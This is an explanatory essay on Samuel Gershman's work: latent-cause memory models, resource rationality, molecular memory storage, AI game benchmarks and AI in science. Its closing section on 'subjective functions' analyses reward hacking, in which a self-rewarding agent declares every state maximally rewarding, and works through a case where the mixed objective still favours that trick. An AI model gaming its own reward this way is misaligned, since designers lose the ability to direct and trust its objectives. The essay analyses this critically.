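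In this paper, Gershman and colleagues simulated other laboratories' results rather than running a new experiment. They mostly used the same settings throughout and aimed to match the pattern of results, not the exact figures. The simulations reproduced the effect of the pause, the greater resistance of old and strong memories, and the finding that drugs that block protein production erase a fear memory after one reminder but tend to spare it after several. They also said what evidence would count against their theory. It predicts that spontaneous recovery should never be complete, but a few studies appear to have found complete recovery. It also predicts that giving a rat something else to do during the pause should abolish the benefit of the reminder.

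By 2017 several other laboratories had replicated the reminder effect and several had failed to. Gershman and colleagues could explain two of the failures, since one team had waited 29 days before the reminder and another had moved the animals to a different box in a different room. Their theory did not cover other differences, such as the pitch of the tone. The later evidence from people is worse. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026), only a minority of subsequent studies replicated the effect, and in one with 244 participants fear returned whether or not they had received a reminder. *Reminder duration determines threat memory modification in humans*, a study that did find an effect, reports that short reminders worked better than long ones. The theory predicts this, because a long reminder gives more evidence for a new cause. But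 the theory deserves little credit for explaining an effect that may occur only under narrow conditions, particularly as the rival model in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* reproduces the same time window.

The most direct challenge is the mouse study from Namboodiri's laboratory, in which rewards that came days after extinction still erased an older memory. Jeong and colleagues gave another group the late rewards without a tone, and those mice then relearned both of their tones slowly. The Bayesian latent-cause models they simulated did not reproduce the differences between the groups. But the rival theory does not obviously explain why gradual extinction works. Every shock in the 2013 extinction sessions still came with the tone, so a memory that stored only how often the tone had preceded a shock should have stayed intact.

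### *What Makes Us Smart*

Gershman argues that a rat whose fear returns has made a sensible guess about a world it can only partly observe, rather than failed to learn. He makes a similar case for people in *What Makes Us Smart* (Gershman, 2021), arguing that many human errors are the unavoidable consequences of using limited data, time, energy and memory well. He traces these errors to inductive bias and approximation bias. Inductive bias is a learner's preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and a learner with little data needs it to choose among them. Approximation bias arises because nobody has the resources to compute every answer exactly.

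A chapter titled "How to never be wrong" concerns beliefs that survive contrary evidence, which Gershman had discussed in a 2019 article of the same name. Suppose that a woman is 90 percent sure that a diet works and, separately, 60 percent sure that she has followed it properly. She will lose weight only if both are true. She loses none. That rules out one combination, which had a probability of 0.54, and leaves three:

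| What might be true | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The diet works, but she did not follow it | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| The diet fails, and she followed it | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| The diet fails, and she did not follow it | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Her confidence in the diet falls only from 0.90 to 0.78, while her confidence that she followed it falls from 0.60 to 0.13. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, though an onlooker might say she is making excuses. If the diet is useless, her error comes from her prior beliefs.

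For approximation, a good example is what Gershman and Lucy Lai call policy compression. Remembering the best action for every situation takes memory. A person with too little of it can save some by treating different situations alike, which means falling back on actions that are usually right. The best compromise is

P(a given s) ∝ P(a) × exp(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the person takes that action overall, and β is larger when more memory is available. Imagine a doctor who sees a common illness 80 percent of the time and a rare one 20 percent of the time, each with its own treatment. If the right treatment is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 2, then the doctor treats the common illness correctly 98 percent of the time and the rare one only 47 percent of the time. The overall rate is 88 percent, which is the best possible with that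 much memory. A working paper on Gershman Lab's publication list, *Optimal use of limited cognitive resources produces bias and noise in medical decisions*, takes the argument into medicine.

This approach, resource rationality, means doing as well as possible with limited data, memory and computation. Gershman set out an early version with Tenenbaum and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research in "Computational rationality", published in *Science* in 2015. They argued that researchers on brains, minds and machines were converging on the idea that a rational agent must weigh the benefit of further thought against the resources it uses.

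The book's reviewers include Mark Rapala, whose review, *Gershman, Samuel. What Makes Us Smart* (2022), appeared in a journal of Pi Gamma Mu, a social science honor society. As of June 2026, Gershman Lab's publication page lists no later book.

### Can a Bayesian model explain anything?

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticized this kind of work in "Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience" (2012), arguing that modelers can change the priors and other assumptions until almost any behavior looks optimal. A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had complained in "Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?" that many such models ignored the mechanisms that produce behavior.

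The rat example supports the first complaint. After one missing shock, the probability of a new cause is 1/3 with α at 1, 0.05 with α at 0.1, and 0.83 with α at 10. Someone who chose α after seeing the rats' behavior could make the model fit either a rat that kept its old memory or one that rewrote it.

Gershman's answer lies mostly in how he works. He qualifies the assumption that people are optimal. In a Kempner Institute interview, *On Cellular Complexity and the Future of Biological Intelligence* (John, 2025), he asks what a well-designed system could achieve when it has little data and can think only a few thoughts. This partly answers Jones and Love, because proposing limits on memory and computation is a claim about mechanism. As for adjustable priors, the 2017 paper kept most of its settings fixed across many experiments, and it cites earlier work in which people's individual values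 of α predicted how much of their fear returned.

This answer is good when the prediction came before the data, as with gradual extinction and the dopamine responses in Babayan's mice. It is weaker for the book's larger claim about human error. A theorist who can choose the limits as well as the priors has more ways to make a mistake look reasonable, so the explanation needs an independent measure of the limits.

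### Where does the brain keep its memories?

The latent-cause theory describes what an animal stores but not where. Gershman doubts that memories are stored only in synapses, the connections between neurons, and his first reason is evolutionary. He told John that memory existed before brains did, and that some of the brain's learning mechanisms probably evolved from older ones inside single cells.

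Another reason for doubt is that synapses change and disappear, while some memories last for decades. Molecules don't last that long either, but cells might have ways to preserve the information in them. In 1984 Francis Crick suggested one that relies on a protein made of two halves, each of which can carry a chemical mark. When a marked half wears out, an unmarked one replaces it. An enzyme then marks the new half, but only if its partner already has a mark. The protein therefore keeps its state even after the cell has replaced every part of it. Crick had synapses in mind, but the mechanism could work elsewhere in a cell. A working paper by John Vastola, Tarun Ramdas and Gershman develops a mathematical model of this switch.

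In "The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity" (*BioSystems*, 2023), Gershman built on his theory of latent causes. He proposed that molecules inside neurons store the animal's model of the world, including what each cause tends to produce. Synapses would store the information the animal uses to quickly infer which cause is active.

Single-celled organisms have no synapses, so they offer a way to test part of this. In 2021 Gershman and three colleagues argued in *eLife* that biologists had been too quick to dismiss Beatrice Gelber's experiments from the 1950s, which seemed to show that the single-celled *Paramecium* could learn to associate two things. *Stentor*, the cell his laboratory studies, produces electrical impulses and uses calcium signals much as neurons do. In a working paper that the laboratory lists for 2026, Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman report associative learning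 in *Stentor*. If other laboratories confirm the result, synapses are not necessary for that kind of learning, though neurons might still do it differently.

The same list includes *Failure to classically condition planarian flatworms*, by Kelso, Snyder and Gershman. Flatworms are part of the history of the molecular theory because James McConnell claimed in the 1960s that untrained worms picked up a learned response by eating trained ones, as if the memory were a chemical. Such claims depend on being able to train the worms. The failure does not bear directly on where memories reside, since flatworms have brains and synapses.

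The case that synapses store memories is strongest for the fear memories Gershman began with. He and his colleagues themselves noted wide agreement that the link between a tone and a shock depends on synapses between the thalamus and the amygdala. After fear conditioning, more AMPA receptors move into those synapses, and blocking that movement impairs the memory. Extinction soon after a reminder removes some of these receptors. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues switched a rat's fear memory off and then back on by weakening and then strengthening connections into the amygdala.

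These experiments show that an animal needs the right synapses to express a fear memory, as Gershman's division of labor also requires, but they do not rule out another record of the memory inside the cell. To support that idea, he would need to find a molecule in a neuron that carries a particular learned association, and show that changing the molecule changes what the animal remembers.

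## What does he say about artificial intelligence?

Gershman told John that people don't really understand intelligence until they build a version of it. He has used what psychologists know about people to argue about what AI systems lack, and he has borrowed algorithms from AI to explain the brain.

### What machines lacked in 2017

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, argues that neural networks could match people's scores on a task without learning or thinking as people do. Such networks had recently matched people at recognizing objects and playing some Atari video games, and journalists had begun to describe them as humanlike. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2017.

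Gershman described five missing ingredients in a talk, also called *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People* (2017). The first two are intuitive theories that appear in infancy, one of physics (objects hold together and don't act on each other at a distance) and one of psychology (other agents have goals and pursue them efficiently). The third is compositionality, which means building new ideas out of old parts. The fourth is learning to learn, in which earlier tasks make later ones faster to learn. The fifth is causality. For example, someone who sees a handwritten digit as the product of pen strokes can recognize new symbols after very few examples. All five reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

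His example was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must perform a long chain of actions almost perfectly before getting any reward. DeepMind's original Atari system scored close to zero. People learn the game reasonably well, and Gershman thought they did so by setting subgoals.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied in "Building machines that learn and think for themselves" (2017). They accepted the list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn their own models of the world, with as little hand-engineering as possible, because nobody has ready-made models for most of real life. Both sides agreed that an intelligent machine needs a model of the world but disagreed about how much of it people should build in.

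### Video games as a test

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing agent with a good deal of built-in knowledge. Gershman and Tenenbaum led the work jointly, and a journal version appeared in 2026. EMPA starts by assuming that a game contains several kinds of object, which may push, destroy or pick up one another, and that there are ways to win and lose, but it has to work out the rules of the particular game. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, and EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the ones that best explain what has happened so far. It explores by bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the game under the most probable rules.

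Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, using this measure:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In a game called *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. Efficiency is the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step, so someone who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Double DQN, a later version of DeepMind's Atari system, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third. Even ignoring the steps it took after that, its efficiency was 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower than that player's. Across all the games tested, EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79, while Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67.

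EMPA started with a large advantage, however. It received a list of the objects and their positions, and its possible rules came from the same description language that programmers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues wanted to measure how much humanlike knowledge helps, not to present Double DQN as a serious rival account of human learning, and they found that it helps a great deal. That supports the 2017 article's list of ingredients, but it doesn't settle whether engineers have to supply them. Gershman's group has since reduced what engineers must supply. In "Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning" (2025), Zergham Ahmed, Gershman and others had a language model write the agent's model of each game as a program.

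General-purpose AI models at first did badly on unfamiliar games. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to adapt 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. Gershman and Tenenbaum were again the senior authors. Each of 106 people played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games, which paused every second so the model could choose its next moves. The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median human score.

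That figure is a geometric mean, so complete failures lower it sharply. A model that reached 25 percent of the human score on 65 games and made no progress on the other 35 (which count as 1 percent each) would average about 8 percent. The real results were much like this. Slow reactions were probably not the main problem, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

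The models in that experiment are now out of date, and scores on a related test, ARC-AGI-3, have risen sharply. The test puts the player in unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The best model at launch scored 0.50 percent, R&D World reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 percent when it keeps only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9 percent when it also keeps its hidden reasoning. In another run where it kept both, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

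Astra's notes bear on the 2017 dispute. They used a compact shorthand to record where the objects were, how they interacted, and the order in which moves had to be made. Gershman and his co-authors therefore seem right that a good player needs a model of how the game works. But DeepMind's researchers seem right that engineers need not build it in, since nobody gave Astra a description language for these games. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so its success doesn't show that a machine could acquire such knowledge from as little data as a child gets.

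Improvement with practice is more modest. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes. Early models hardly improved. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one setting. Other leading models gained two or three. ARC-AGI-3's games wait for the player and always respond the same way, so Astra's score there is a poor guide to how it would do on the faster games in AI GameStore.

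### Has the brain taught AI researchers much?

In the 2017 talk, Gershman said that ideas flow both ways between neuroscience and AI. He said that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were "directly inspired" by biology and behavior when they developed temporal-difference learning, the algorithm that uses the reward prediction error. He later became more skeptical. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) argued that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

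Gershman was responding to prominent claims such as that of Demis Hassabis and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that "better understanding biological brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines". In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that combines the two. Gershman's general objection was that researchers cannot discover a computational principle from recordings of neurons alone. They have to know what kind of structure to look for, and neuroscientists have usually learned this from other fields, such as information theory and statistical mechanics.

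He then examined two favorite examples of the opposing view. One is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision for years. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, published in 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Such a network uses identical copies of one detector to detect the same pattern at every position in an image, which greatly reduces how much it has to learn. A layer with 10,000 detectors, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, has 250,000 connection strengths to learn if the detectors all differ, but only 25 if they are copies.

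But Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed from one another. In their 1959 paper, the regions that the cells responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and varied in layout. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both. The assumption that made the networks practical, that the cells are copies of one another, therefore contradicted the biology from the start.

Gershman compared two of Sutton and Barto's publications on animal conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second used temporal-difference learning. He reasoned that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, Sutton and Barto should have had it in 1981. In between, they had worked out the structure of the learning problem, and the dopamine findings came later still.

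These histories are good evidence that biological data did not supply the finished algorithms, but weaker evidence that the data were dispensable. Fukushima got the idea of stacking local detectors from the visual cortex, even if he then simplified it, and Sutton and Barto might not have chosen their problem without an interest in how animals learn. Gershman acknowledged that both cases involved real inspiration. In 2017 he had also listed selective attention, external working memory and the replaying of past experience as features of AI systems that owed something, at least in the abstract, to psychology and neuroscience. A modest version of Hassabis and Zador's claim is still defensible, but neither example gives much support to their stronger claim that studying the brain will provide the recipe for AI.

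Gershman proposed that researchers look for convergence between engineering and neuroscience. If engineers invent an algorithm because it works, and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, he saw that as a clue that the algorithm is promising, at least for building humanlike intelligence. He did not think convergence was necessary or sufficient for a good algorithm, and considered it most useful when existing tests can't distinguish between candidate algorithms.

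He developed one possible case with Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie in "Key-value memory in the brain" (*Neuron*, 2025). Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, represent each item in two ways. The key is for finding the item, and the value is the content that comes back. The network compares a query with every key and mixes the values according to how well their keys match:

weight of item i = exp(match with key i) / sum of exp(match) over all the items

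If a query matches one key with a score of 3 and another with a score of 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the network retrieves mostly the first value.

Separating keys from values allows the keys to be optimized for finding a memory and the values for storing it accurately. Someone who parks in the same garage every day has many nearly identical memories of parking there. Good keys would exaggerate the differences between these memories, for instance by emphasizing the day, while the values should record each parking space correctly. Gershman, Fiete and Irie argued that the brain may also separate the two, storing keys in the hippocampus and values in the cortex. On this view, a person can forget something that is still stored because no available cue matches its key.

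The similarity is suggestive, but Gershman and his coauthors already had the algorithm in mind when they reviewed the evidence, much of which came from experiments that other researchers had run for other reasons. By Gershman's own argument, such data can only be interpreted that way. A new experiment designed to distinguish key-value memory from older theories would therefore be stronger evidence than another reinterpretation.

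### Who should choose the scientific problems?

Gershman later joined Botvinick, who had led DeepMind's reply in 2017, in a debate about language models in science. "How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?" (*PNAS*, 2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, presents the differing views of four groups. Eric Schulz's group thought that working with a language model was not fundamentally different from working with a human colleague. Botvinick and Gershman argued that humans should remain responsible for deciding the direction of science.

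Gershman has also written about what machines can do in science. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) distinguishes an "easy problem" from a "hard problem". In the easy problem, scientists have already specified the inputs, the outputs and an objective function, the quantity that a learning system is set to maximize or minimize. The machine then searches for a solution, which may still take formidable engineering. The hard problem is to come up with a problem worth solving. Scientists must decide which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must satisfy, and often revise both after learning that the original problem was the wrong one.

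Their history of oxygen illustrates the difference. In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury. The first was that mercury was made of mercury-calx (its oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed metals lost when heated. The second was that mercury-calx was made of mercury and a gas. The program found the contradiction and repaired it with the smallest change. But most continental chemists of the 18th century did not think that air took part in chemical reactions at all. Antoine Lavoisier first had to bring gases into chemistry, weigh them, and insist that the totals before and after a reaction balance. Rose and Langley did this part of the work for the program when they chose its two statements.

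Battleday and Gershman made a similar point about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It cut the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometers, which made the predictions precise enough for biologists to use. They attributed part of this success to the designers' decision to change the problem from explaining how a chain of amino acids folds to predicting only its final shape. This let the designers use large databases of protein sequences. As a result, however, AlphaFold2 does not explain the folding process and is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

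In their view, choosing problems depends partly on taste, which graduate students learn from their advisors and an AI scientist would also need to acquire. They concluded that, for now, only humans could solve the hard problem. In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) tried to make part of that problem precise. They wrote formal rules for forming new concepts and used them to reconstruct, as a program, Einstein's path to the idea that time is relative. This shows that a computer can represent such a step once someone knows where it leads, but not that it can find the step in advance.

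Battleday and Gershman came closest to finding an exception in the AI Scientist, a 2024 system of language models that proposes changes to a machine learning program, tests them and writes papers about the results. They wrote that it was arguably the first artificial scientist to address the hard problem. But people gave it the starting code and the overall aim of reducing the program's error. Most of its ideas were to split up variables, add components like those that had worked elsewhere, or combine such changes. Battleday and Gershman left open whether its successors could make radical discoveries.

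The two kinds of problem are not clearly separate. A mathematical conjecture is already fully stated, so proving it is an easy problem by their definition. They also wrote that easy problems need no conceptual breakthroughs, but a proof may depend on concepts that nobody had when the conjecture was posed. An AI system that finds such a proof does more than the label "easy" implies, though it has not shown that it can recognize a problem worth posing.

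### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposed a way for AI systems to decide what to pursue, which they will need if they are ever to find their own problems. A subjective function is his term for a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own state and guides its choice of goals. The agent picks a goal, gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it, and learns how to get there.

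An agent that simply maximized value would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach. Gershman's agent instead looks for goals that should turn out better than it currently predicts. It adds up the reward prediction errors it can expect on the way, with later ones counted for less:

U = expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each δ adds the agent's estimate for the next situation and subtracts its estimate for the present one. If the estimates stay fixed during the calculation, every estimate except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

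U = V − V̂

where V is the goal's true value under the agent's way of acting and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach but not yet learned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The same goal, once learned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Impossible, and the agent knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse than the agent thinks | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The agent is drawn to the first goal, loses interest once it has mastered it, and moves on to another.

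Gershman connected this to children's play. In one experiment, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz put pencils on a wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Most four- and five-year-olds who were simply told to get a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump.

Gershman made resistance to self-deception one of his requirements for a good subjective function, because an agent that sets its own rewards might declare every situation infinitely rewarding and live in permanent bliss. Natural selection prevents this in animals, since an animal that enjoys falling off cliffs won't live long. Gershman argued that his agent would not benefit from the trick, because once it came to expect constant reward, V̂ would catch up with V and U would fall to zero. The agent could try to keep its errors large by learning slowly, but then it would obtain less value.

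Earlier machine learning researchers dealt with this danger, a form of reward hacking, by tying any learned objective to an outside measure of performance. Gershman noted that objectives of that kind are not truly subjective. His own proposal has no such tie, so the protection has to come from the formula. It weakens in the version he recommends for actual use, which mixes in ordinary value:

αV + (1 − α)U

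Here α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The unlearned goal in the table is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.53. An agent that could give itself a reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 10. Even after its estimate reached that value, the constant reward would still be worth 0.1 × 10, or 1, which is more than the honest goal. Gershman suggested in a footnote that differences in α might make some people more prone than others to reward hacking and self-deception. A designer would still need to limit which rewards the agent can choose.

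As psychology, the theory is promising but easy to fit to results after the fact. Gershman used it to explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing. If they are too optimistic, V̂ is above V and the news will probably be bad. He also used it to explain why pigeons will give up half their food for a light that tells them early whether food is coming, on the assumption that they are too pessimistic. Because the theory can fit either behavior, depending on the estimate, a test would have to measure people's estimates before they choose. Gershman called for experiments on whether the theory can predict which goals people select. He acknowledged that it is not yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.
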